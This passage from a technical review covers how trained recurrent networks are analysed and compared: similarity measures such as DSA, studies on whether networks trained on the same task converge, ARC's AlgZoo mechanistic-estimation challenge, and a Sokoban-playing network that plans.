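*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (Mai and Clarke, 2026) describes InputDSA as comparing the two networks' lists $B, AB, A^2B, \dots$, which give the effect of an input after successive steps. InputDSA can also report separate distances for recurrence and input.

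The method assumes that the recorded inputs include all the relevant ones and that an input's effect doesn't depend on the network's state. Gated networks can violate the second assumption. For example, in a sentiment classifier, "not" changes the effect of the next word. The inputs must also vary independently enough of the state for the fit to separate $A$ from $B$.

Mai and Clarke applied InputDSA to 100 echo-state networks with fixed recurrent weights, each part of an agent that learned to control a simulated body. They report that the ten best networks had similar dynamics, while the ten worst differed from one another. In these tasks the agent's actions affect its next observation, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the input from those of the recurrence. One recommended fitting procedure was unstable on these networks and gave distances above a million, so they used a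 simpler one that assumes the whole state is observed.

### Comparing noisy trajectories

Noise can reveal recurrent dynamics, but comparing the variance of the state at each step isn't always enough to tell two networks apart. Suppose the first network in the table ($\lambda = 1$) receives noise of variance 1 at every step, and the second ($\lambda = 0.5$) receives noise of variance 1, 1.75 and 2.5 over three steps. The variance of the state is then 1, 2 and 3 in both networks, but the covariance between the first two states is 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second.

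*Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* applied stochastic shape distances to recurrent dynamics. These distances compare only the mean and covariance at each moment, so they miss this difference. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues' causal optimal transport distance also includes covariances between moments. It measures how much one network's random trajectories must change to become the other's, when the matching can't use information from the future. They tuned the inputs and noise of three systems so that the means and covariances matched at every moment, and their distance still distinguished the systems. DSA also distinguished them with well-chosen settings, but failed with some others.

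The optimal transport distance uses only means and covariances, which describe a process completely only if it is Gaussian. It also needs enough trials to estimate them, and the covariance matrix for 100 units over 100 time steps has 100 million entries. The distance counts a difference in noise level as a difference between networks, while DSA largely ignores it, so the choice between them depends on whether one wants to compare noise. Without noise, the covariances are zero and only the Procrustes comparison of mean trajectories remains.

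### Cutting the cost

Ostrow and colleagues report that one DSA comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a GPU. At 30 seconds each, comparing all 28,680 pairs among 240 networks would take about ten days.

In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed in two ways. They choose the number of dimensions automatically by discarding components too small to distinguish from noise. They also offer three faster ways to search for the best alignment without restoring exact orthogonality after every step.

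The cutoff for small components comes from a theory that assumes unstructured noise of equal strength in every measurement. In a test on a three-dimensional chaotic system observed through 128 noisy channels, the cutoff correctly selected three dimensions at moderate noise levels. Fast DSA still looks for an approximately orthogonal alignment, so Godara and colleagues' objections also apply to it.

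## Do networks trained on the same task find the same solution?

Researchers usually explain one trained network, or a handful, and hope the explanation applies to others trained on the same task. If it doesn't, explaining one flip-flop network reveals little about how recurrent networks in general store bits. For neuroscientists, a trained network is also a weaker hypothesis about a brain if another training run could have produced a different mechanism.

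### Thousands of networks on three tasks

The best-known evidence for a common solution comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained networks on three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave generator and context-dependent integration. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (the plain RNN, GRU, LSTM and a simpler gated design), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. For each of the 96 combinations, they searched for the training settings that gave the lowest error, then trained 30 networks from different random starts, making 2,880 networks per task.

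One study compared the geometry of the networks' activity with SVCCA, which correlates the main directions of activity in two networks. On all three tasks it tested, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function.

To compare the dynamics of the flip-flop networks, they turned each network's fixed points into a graph:

1. Find the fixed points with the input pulses off.
2. Start the network 100 times a small distance from each fixed point, and record the fixed point at which it ends up.
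3. Put the proportions in a table with one row and one column for each fixed point.
4. Order the fixed points by the outputs they produce, so that a given row refers to corresponding points in every network.
5. Measure the distance between two networks' tables.

For the one-unit flip-flop, each attractor's row has a 1 on the diagonal because the state always returns to it. The row for the unstable point at 0 has about ½ for each attractor. The table is the same whether the recurrent weight is 1.5 or 2, although the attractors are in different places.

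A representative three-bit network had eight attractors, along with unstable fixed points that had one, two or three unstable dimensions. The graphs varied far less between architectures than the geometry did. The fixed points of the sine-wave and integration networks were much like those found in earlier studies. The sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each sine wave, and the integration networks had an approximate line attractor in each context.

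The experiments support a weaker claim than the one Al Mubasher and Awad make in their 2026 survey, where they treat it as settled that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions".

### What the comparison left out

The graph comparison works only if two networks have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues dropped every network with an unusual number. They report that this removed less than 10% of the networks, but the removed networks are the most likely to have a different solution. Some may have looked unusual only because the search missed a fixed point.

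The other two tasks are weaker tests. In the sine wave task, the networks have one fixed point for each sine wave, so the graph can hardly vary. LSTMs with ReLU also trained poorly on this task, and excluding them removed 360 of the 2,880 networks. On the integration task, the graphs clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. The plain RNNs integrated along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while the gated networks spread the integration over many such directions. Whether these are the same solution depends on whether the number of directions matters to the explanation.

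The flip-flop graph also leaves out how the network responds to pulses. In the one-unit example, a pulse of 1.5 flips the bit if the recurrent weight is 1.5 but not if the weight is 2, even though both weights give the same graph.

Geometric comparisons can also exaggerate differences between networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used SVCCA to compare trained and untrained plain RNNs given the inputs of the integration task. On average, the trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other than to the tanh networks. SVCCA was therefore more sensitive to the activation function than to whether a network could do the task.

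### Different mechanisms behind the same performance

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They began with a network of two tanh units and no input, trained to move from the state $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ in 10 units of time. Training from 10,000 random initializations produced qualitatively different solutions. Some networks had a stable fixed point near the target, and others had a limit cycle that passed near it. In still others, activity grew, passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

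A linear network with two time steps shows how this can happen. Each of these weight matrices takes $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ at step 2:

| Weights | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}$ | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−1, 0) |
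| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) |

One network stays at the target, one keeps rotating and one decays, but a test at step 2 can't distinguish them.

We can work out all the solutions. If the first column of the matrix is $(a, c)$, the state at step 1 is $(a, c)$. The entry $c$ can't be zero, because the second number would then stay at 0 forever. For every $a$ and every nonzero $c$, exactly one matrix solves the task:

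$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & -a^2/c \\ c & 1/c - a \end{pmatrix}$$

The solutions therefore form two separate sheets, one with positive $c$ and one with negative $c$. All three networks in the table have positive $c$, so we could gradually change one into another without ever failing the task. Gradually changing any of them into a solution with negative $c$ would make the network fail the task along the way. In the tanh network, Turner and colleagues found some solutions on a continuous surface and others on separate islands. They conclude that the starting weights largely determine which solution training reaches.

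They then trained 400 plain RNNs on each of three larger tasks. They describe the hyperparameters as identical, though the networks ranged from 20 to 50 units. In interval reproduction, a network receives a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps apart, and has to respond after waiting for the same interval again. Two of the trained networks did this as follows:

- One network used separate regions of state space for the two waits. During the first wait, its state moved onto a limit cycle, so it can't distinguish a very long interval from one that is a full cycle longer.
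- The other used the same path for both waits. "Ready" started a countdown from the longest trained interval, and "Set" moved the state to the point from which the response would come after the right delay. If "Set" came too late, the network responded without it.

In delayed discrimination, a network compares two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks trained on this task stored the first pulse's size with slow points, and others used limit cycles.

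Fixed-point graphs can't capture mechanisms that depend heavily on transient dynamics, so Turner and colleagues built a different kind of graph. They ran each network for a long time with various sequences of inputs, then merged states that had the same output and the same past and future under those inputs. For interval reproduction, four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks, so the networks differed but most found one of a few solutions. Architecture also mattered, because the most common solution among GRUs didn't occur in any of the 400 plain RNNs.

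### What makes solutions more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat variety as something to measure and control. By solution degeneracy they mean that networks with similar performance on a task differ internally or respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. They trained 3,400 plain RNNs on four tasks, stopping each one at a fixed error for its task, and measured degeneracy at three levels:

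- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay, in delayed discrimination) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance, which compares linear models fitted to two networks' activity, over all pairs of networks.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two recurrent matrices after relabelling the units to make them as similar as possible.

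They then varied four factors, with these effects on degeneracy:

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty for high-rank or dense weights | Less | Less | Less |

Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. Networks trained on the harder tasks had dynamics that differed less from one another (lower dynamical degeneracy). This supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which proposes that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. The networks' weights differed more, however, because training moved them further from their random starting values.

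Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity, rather than leaving it to rely on the random features it started with. Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on ordinary trials, but their errors on longer trials differed more, perhaps because they had overfitted the training trials.

In the usual setup, larger networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied. But when Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning constant, larger networks became more alike.

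An average distance can't show whether there is one solution or several. If 50 networks form two groups of 25, with identical dynamics within each group and a distance of 1 between the groups, the average over all pairs is 0.51, the same as if every pair were 0.51 apart. The task comparison may also depend on how well DSA describes the activity. A 32-bit flip-flop can store about 4.3 billion combinations of bits, and any recording samples very few of them, so a linear model of fixed size may capture less of the activity than it does for three bits. That could make networks look more alike than they are.

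### Solutions that ordinary training misses

A solution can exist even if thousands of training runs fail to find it. The penalized networks in Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 paper illustrate this. For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan also trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks (context-dependent integration, the flip-flop and remembering an angle), with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. All 120 ordinary networks found the familiar attractor solutions.

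They attribute this to a simplicity bias, in which training tends to find solutions with a few low-dimensional attractors and to reuse the same dynamics where possible. The penalty countered this bias by limiting how well the old network's activity could be predicted from the new network's. If the penalty instead limited how well the new activity could be predicted from the old, a network could easily satisfy it by keeping a copy of the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

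The penalized networks remembered an angle without fixed-point attractors, as they had on the flip-flop and integration tasks. One had a line of unstable fixed points instead of the usual ring, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated during the delay. On flip-flop trials, the penalized networks' outputs had small but noticeable errors. Ordinary networks usually did better under training conditions, but some penalized ones did better with heavy noise. For example, the penalized angle network outperformed the ordinary networks when the noise was highest and the memory period longest, but did worse when the memory period was short. These comparisons involve only one or two penalized networks per task, so they show that other solutions exist but not how many.

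Changing a network's weights can also turn an ordinary solution into a different one without changing the task. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes walks through weight space from five trained flip-flop networks, along directions in which the error should change very little. Undirected walks produced networks whose dynamics differed about as much as those of independently trained networks. Walks steered towards different dynamics produced larger differences with smaller changes to the weights.

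### Efficiency and robustness as selectors

If a task allows many solutions, something other than the task must determine which one a network finds. Qian and Pehlevan (2026) work out which solutions minimize different cost functions in linear networks that recall a single value after a delay $\tau$. The task does not restrict the output at any other time.

Minimizing the weights produces a single slow mode, with a rank-one recurrent matrix $W = \alpha cc^\top$, where $c$ is the readout direction. For delays of at least one time constant, the best $\alpha$ approaches 1. Qian and Pehlevan also show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights reaches a similar solution. In this case, the simplicity bias amounts to a bias toward small weights.

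Minimizing activity favours the amplifying chains described earlier. With $N$ units, the total activity penalty can't fall below $\tau/N$, and a suitable chain comes within a constant factor of this limit. A larger network can therefore hold the value with less activity, but it needs more links and larger total weights.

A short calculation explains why the networks with the least activity are so sensitive to noise. Let $x(t)$ be the network's state after it receives the value 1, and let $q(t)$ be the sensitivity of the final output to a small change in each unit at time $t$. In a linear network that recalls the value correctly,

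$$q(t)^\top x(t) = 1$$

at every moment of the delay. If the state shrinks to a length of 0.1, the sensitivity must have a length of at least 10, and a disturbance of 0.01 in the most sensitive direction changes the output by at least 0.1. Adding up the squared lengths over time gives

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

where $E_x$ is the total activity and $E_q$ the total sensitivity to noise. No linear network can make both small for a long delay.

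The exact bound doesn't hold for tanh networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar pattern when they trained such networks to remember 1 or −1. When the penalty on weights was large enough relative to the penalty on activity, the networks stored the two values in stable fixed points. Below a critical ratio of the two penalties, the fixed-point solutions disappeared and the networks used high-rank weights and transient activity. The task was the same, so the change in mechanism came from the penalties.

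They also trained networks to reproduce one projection of activity recorded in mouse motor cortex. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate bias toward low activity best reproduced the recordings and the strong effect of low-variance directions on choices. This suggests that the bias of ordinary training may differ from whatever shapes the brain's solution.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. When Turner and colleagues tested context-dependent integration, one of the tasks from the 2019 study, they also found only quantitative differences between networks. They conjecture that solutions vary less when a task requires an informative output at every step. A flip-flop network outputs all three bits at every step, so its output always reflects everything it has to store. In interval reproduction, the output stays at zero while the network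 measures the interval, so different networks can measure it in different ways.

How precisely the task specifies the output probably also matters. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. The score covered all but the first half second of each 4.5-second interval, but it depended only on how much of the output's power fell in the right frequency band, not on the exact waveform. All 20 networks used a separate population of units for the slowest rhythm, but how the other three shared units varied between runs, as did the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms.

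Qian and Pehlevan's penalized networks solved the flip-flop and integration tasks differently from ordinary networks, so even requiring a precise output at every step doesn't determine the mechanism. The agreement among ordinary networks on these tasks must come partly from the bias of training. Changing what training favours could therefore lead to different solutions even on tasks where ordinary networks have been very consistent.

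A smaller part of the disagreement comes from the level at which the networks are described. This explains how the 2019 networks could differ in geometry but share a fixed-point graph. It doesn't explain why some networks use slow points and others use limit cycles in delayed discrimination, because these are different dynamical objects. Testing beyond the training range also reveals differences that don't appear in ordinary trials, as the table of linear networks shows.

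### Making universality testable

Suppose someone claims that recurrent networks solve the three-bit flip-flop with eight attractors. To test this, we would need to know several things:

- Which networks does it cover? The claim should specify the architectures, sizes, initial weights, training settings and penalties, along with the error below which a network counts as having learned the task. It should also count networks that the analysis can't handle, instead of dropping them.
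- Which differences matter? Two networks can have eight attractors each and still differ in their saddles, their response to pulses or the number of slow directions. If the claim uses a distance such as DSA, it needs a threshold chosen in advance.
- Which states and inputs does it cover? A network might have a ninth attractor that no sequence of training pulses reaches, or lose a bit only on trials much longer than those in training.
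- How similar are networks that don't share the solution? Untrained networks and networks trained on other tasks provide a baseline, without which a high similarity score may reflect only a shared architecture.

The claim also needs a stated limit on the acceptable rate of exceptions. Qian and Pehlevan found no exceptions among their 40 ordinary networks on each task, but if 7% of all such networks were exceptions, a random sample of 40 would still contain none about one time in 20.

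The penalized flip-flop networks refute the claim that every possible solution uses eight attractors, if their slightly imperfect outputs meet the error limit. They don't refute the weaker claim that ordinary training nearly always finds eight, because that depends on how often ordinarily trained networks find a different number.

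## Can a small recurrent network be explained from its weights?

Claims about how thousands of networks solve a task rest on explanations of individual networks, and these explanations usually leave most of the weights unexplained. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released a set of small recurrent networks and transformers, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

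Both of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 the answer is the first position. The update is that of a plain RNN with ReLU and no constants:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = V h_n$$

The matrix $V$ turns the final state into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. ARC analysed three networks of this kind:

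| Hidden units | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Nearly complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

### Two units and six regions

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network without constants is linear in its inputs, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. ARC rescaled the units so that their input weights are 1 and −1, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The recurrent weights then have the form

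$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -p & q \\ r & -s \end{pmatrix}$$

with $p$ and $s$ between 0 and 1, and $q$ and $r$ at least 1.

Suppose that the first number, $x_1$, is positive. The state after it is $(x_1, 0)$, and the state after the second number is

$$\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - p x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(r x_1 - x_2)\right)$$

Let $\Delta$ be the second position's score minus the first's. The first unit lowers $\Delta$ with some weight $A$, and the second raises it with some weight $B$. That gives three regions:

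- If $x_2 > r x_1$, only the first unit is active, and $\Delta = A(p x_1 - x_2)$. This is negative, so the network correctly picks the first number as the smaller.
- If $x_2 < p x_1$, only the second unit is active, and $\Delta = B(r x_1 - x_2)$. This is positive, which is also correct.
- In between, both units are active, and $\Delta = (Ap + Br)\,x_1 - (A + B)\,x_2$.

The network can make mistakes only in the middle region, which contains the line $x_1 = x_2$. It makes none there if $Ap + Br = A + B$. A negative $x_1$ gives three more regions and the condition $Aq + Bs = A + B$. In the trained network both conditions hold to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the network gives the wrong answer in two thin slivers beside the line. These slivers cover about 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$ of all directions in the plane, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Setting all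 four recurrent weights to size 1 removes the error.

### What counts as an explanation for ARC

This analysis derives the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC calls a number derived this way a mechanistic estimate, and holds that an explanation of a trained network amounts to such an estimate. The alternative is to run the network on random inputs and assume it behaves similarly on others.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that reads $n$ bits. By a rough argument, its average output should be 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would then estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimate would rise only to $100/2^n$, because nothing yet explains why the untried inputs should behave like the tried ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people may disagree about which methods qualify.

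One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the two-unit network, an estimate that took only a few operations was as precise as random sampling would be with tens of thousands of samples.

The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduces with a circuit of logic gates. The circuit has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each combination. Noticing that the last gate is an OR uses 1 bit and makes TRUE the more likely output, which reduces the total to about 107 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so the final OR must give TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no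 surprise.

For the two-unit network, ARC counts 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four outer regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. (In the derivation above, the four comparisons follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so 36 bits might be enough.) By this measure, an explanation is complete if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Nobody knows that number exactly, and ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches it.

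### When the regions multiply

Checking every region quickly becomes impractical. Sixteen units have $2^{16}$ on/off combinations at each step, which allows up to $2^{160}$ patterns over ten steps. Most of these presumably never occur. But if each check takes one bit to record, even 14,000 checks would take more than the 13,824 bits needed to store 432 weights as 32-bit numbers, and an explanation longer than the weights explains very little.

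For the four-unit network, ARC reduced the number of checks by using approximate symmetries. In the exact version of the two-unit network, for example, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two units' activities, so half the regions mirror the other half and need no separate check. A trained network's symmetries hold only roughly, so using more of them saves computation but makes the result less accurate. ARC's two estimates of the four-unit network's accuracy were about as efficient as sampling. Its researchers are less sure that they fully understand this network, but they understood it well enough to build an improved version by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

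### A running maximum in two units

With 16 units and ten numbers, ARC looked instead for units whose activity has a recognisable meaning. Two of them receive almost nothing from the other 14. If we call their activities $a$ and $b$, and round their weights to the nearest whole number, the update is

$$a \to \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad b \to \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - b)$$

Neither activity can be negative, so the new $a$ is just $a + b$. The new $b$ is the amount by which $x$ exceeds $a + b$, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is therefore

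$$a + b + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - (a + b)) = \max(a + b,\, x)$$

Since both units start at 0, their sum is always the largest number so far (or 0, if every number has been negative). Unit $a$ holds the maximum as it was one step earlier, and $b$ holds the latest increase. On the list 0.5, 1.2, 0.3 they do this:

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
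| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Keeping the two parts separate lets other units use them separately. A third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - x)$ and a fourth computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - x)$, both from the values of $a$ and $b$ before the update. When 0.3 arrives, $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 and 0.7, so these units give 0.9 and 0.2. The third unit's output is the maximum of the whole list, 1.2, minus the latest number, 0.3. The fourth unit's output is 0.5 minus 0.3, where 0.5 is the maximum when the previous number, 1.2, is left out.

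Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the maximum falls to the second-largest. Here it falls by 0.7, from 1.2 to 0.5, so 1.2 is the largest number and 0.5 is the second-largest. A fifth unit combines the other four to compute the maximum without the number two places before the latest. ARC extended the pattern by hand to a 22-unit network, which computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out and reaches 99% accuracy.

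### From features to an accuracy

The trained network has 16 units, so it can't be a copy of the 22-unit network. ARC explains five of its units, and most of the other eleven have many strong connections. Rounding the weights also introduces errors, which matter more for the more complicated units.

So the features don't yet give an estimate of the accuracy. The 22-unit network is wrong 1% of the time and the trained network 4.7%, and the description of the five units doesn't explain the difference. Sampling 1,000 random lists estimates the trained network's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, using about three million multiplications. ARC's open challenge is to match sampling mechanistically. To prevent anyone from succeeding by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

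This standard suits ARC's purposes for explanations, which include estimating the probability of failures too rare to show up in a sample. It is less suitable as a general measure of understanding. Someone who knows how the running-maximum pair works has learned something true about the network and can predict what happens if the pair is removed. An estimate could also pass without teaching anyone anything, since ARC expects that a full explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. But the standard exposes a common weakness of feature-based explanations, which is that it's hard to tell how much of the behaviour they leave out.

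### Attempts on the challenge

Two readers attempted the challenge and shared informal notes on their work in progress in the comments on the post. Neither claims a complete explanation.

One commenter on *AlgZoo* found that the recurrent input to four of the units is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit is very good ($R^2 = 0.992$, though nearer 0.95 for some subsets), but it was made to recorded activity, and the commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce that activity. The fit also doesn't explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number, which it has to report.

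The other commenter, Martin Keane, took an approach closer to the dynamical tradition. In his account, the hidden state follows a spiral after a large input, and the readout converts the angle reached on the spiral into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. He then fixed the pattern of active units, which is fairly stable after a large input, and multiplied the resulting linear steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalues of these matrices range in size from 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest number comes first, and from 1.37 to 2.91 when it comes second. Since each matrix can cover several steps, these aren't growth rates per step.

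Keane also reports that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all but the two largest inputs are set to zero. I think this is the most useful clue in the comments, because it suggests that the errors come from interference by the eight smaller numbers. A perfect account of how the network handles two large inputs would therefore predict an accuracy of 100%, not 95.3%. Someone asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate, and pointed out that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

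ARC's later paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), reported estimates that beat sampling for wide feedforward networks with random weights, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers, starting from a Gaussian and tracking the most important deviations from it. ARC says the method would need adapting for trained networks, where other deviations can matter much more. In the running-maximum pair, for example, unit $b$ is active on the tenth number only if that number sets a new maximum, so its activation is exactly zero about 90% of the time, which is far from Gaussian.

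The proposed remedy is to give the method extra information about the structure that training created. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. None of this work claims to have met the challenge.

### What fixed points would add

With no input, the running-maximum pair has the update $(a, b) \to (a + b, 0)$. Every state with $b = 0$ is a fixed point, and any other state reaches one in a single step, so the pair is a line attractor. At a fixed point with $a > 0$, the Jacobian is

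$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is $(1, 1)$. Linearization therefore correctly identifies $a + b$ as the stored quantity, with no need to guess what the units mean.

The linear description gets the computation wrong, though. Unit $b$ is switched off at these fixed points, so the derivative of the update with respect to the input is zero. This would mean that no input has any effect, but in fact any number larger than $a$ replaces the stored value. An integrator and a running maximum can have the same line of fixed points but differ in how an input changes a state on that line.

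Positions are harder still. Each unit that leaves out a recent number always leaves out the one at the same distance back from the latest input, so information about a given number has to move to other units as more numbers arrive, as in a shift register. The network also receives a new input at every step and is read out immediately after the tenth number, before its state has had time to settle. A fixed-point search would probably find the stored maximum and miss most of the rest.

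It would make more sense to multiply the Jacobians along a trajectory. For a ReLU network without bias terms, the product is the exact linear map that the network applies in the input's region, so the dynamical analysis and the weight-level analysis become the same calculation. Averaging over the enormous number of regions would still be difficult.

If a system is simple enough, a dynamical explanation can provide an estimate of its accuracy without simulation. In the one-unit flip-flop with a recurrent weight of 1.5, a pulse must be larger than 1.29 to flip the bit from a settled state. If pulses are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, about 8% of them should fail to flip it.

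Ságodi and colleagues' bound on memory error probably comes closest to explaining a trained network of ordinary size from its weights, but it depends on a drift speed that they measured at states found by running the network. Low-rank theory also derives behaviour from weights, but applying it to an ordinary trained network usually requires fitting a low-rank copy first. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested their improved bag-of-words classifier by running it on reviews, so its accuracy is good evidence for their mechanism but not a mechanistic estimate. None of these studies compared an accuracy deduced from the weights with one estimated by sampling with the same amount of compute.

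### A recurrent network that plans

Weight-level analysis has gone further in a much larger network, though the explanation was judged by a less strict standard. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that a network trained on this game by trial and error forms a plan that improves with extra computation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of how it does so in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

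The network has three layers of convolutional LSTMs, which run three times for each move in the game. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each with one number per square, so the three hidden states together contain 9,600 numbers on a 10 × 10 board.

Of the 96 channels, 59 turned out to hold the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will get pushed right. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones, so two boxes can have plans that cross the same square at different times. The network builds a plan as follows:

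1. Kernels that read the board activate these path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the path. This removes its last few steps and allows an alternative to develop.
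4. Where two directions compete on one square, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested both the channels and the kernels. Erasing what the path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box-movement channels made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in only 53.2% of cases, which the researchers attribute to cases where the agent was pushing a box and those channels didn't matter.

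The tests on the weights are more impressive because they depend on the proposed algorithm, not just on the meaning of the channels. On a level with two equally good routes, one route normally suppresses the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starts.

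The mechanism also explains why the agent tends to take shorter routes, which connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Although training penalised every step, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path values reflect a route's length. By exploiting this mechanism, they could make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

They describe the work as partial. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they don't derive the share of levels that the network solves, so the explanation wouldn't meet ARC's standard. They present the network as a clear case of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence for a planning procedure is strong, but whether that amounts to pursuing a goal depends more on the definition, since the value function they describe is their interpretation of the same path channels.

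A list of fixed points would be a poor substitute for this account, because each level is a different input with its own fixed points, while the kernels are the same on every level. But a fixed-point search could complement the account, because the network can keep computing on an unchanging board, which provides the constant input the search needs. If the account of competing routes is right, the level with two equally good routes should have an attractor for each route and a saddle between them, and cutting the kernels that connect the two directions should replace these with a single attractor in which both plans remain active.

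## Does the approach carry over to transformers and state-space models?

Most large language models are transformers, which, unlike the Sokoban network, don't repeatedly apply the same weights to a state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba carry a state from token to token, but their recurrence is linear in that state, so they can't have the attractors and saddles found in a trained flip-flop network.

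### What repeats in each architecture

A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and a small feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

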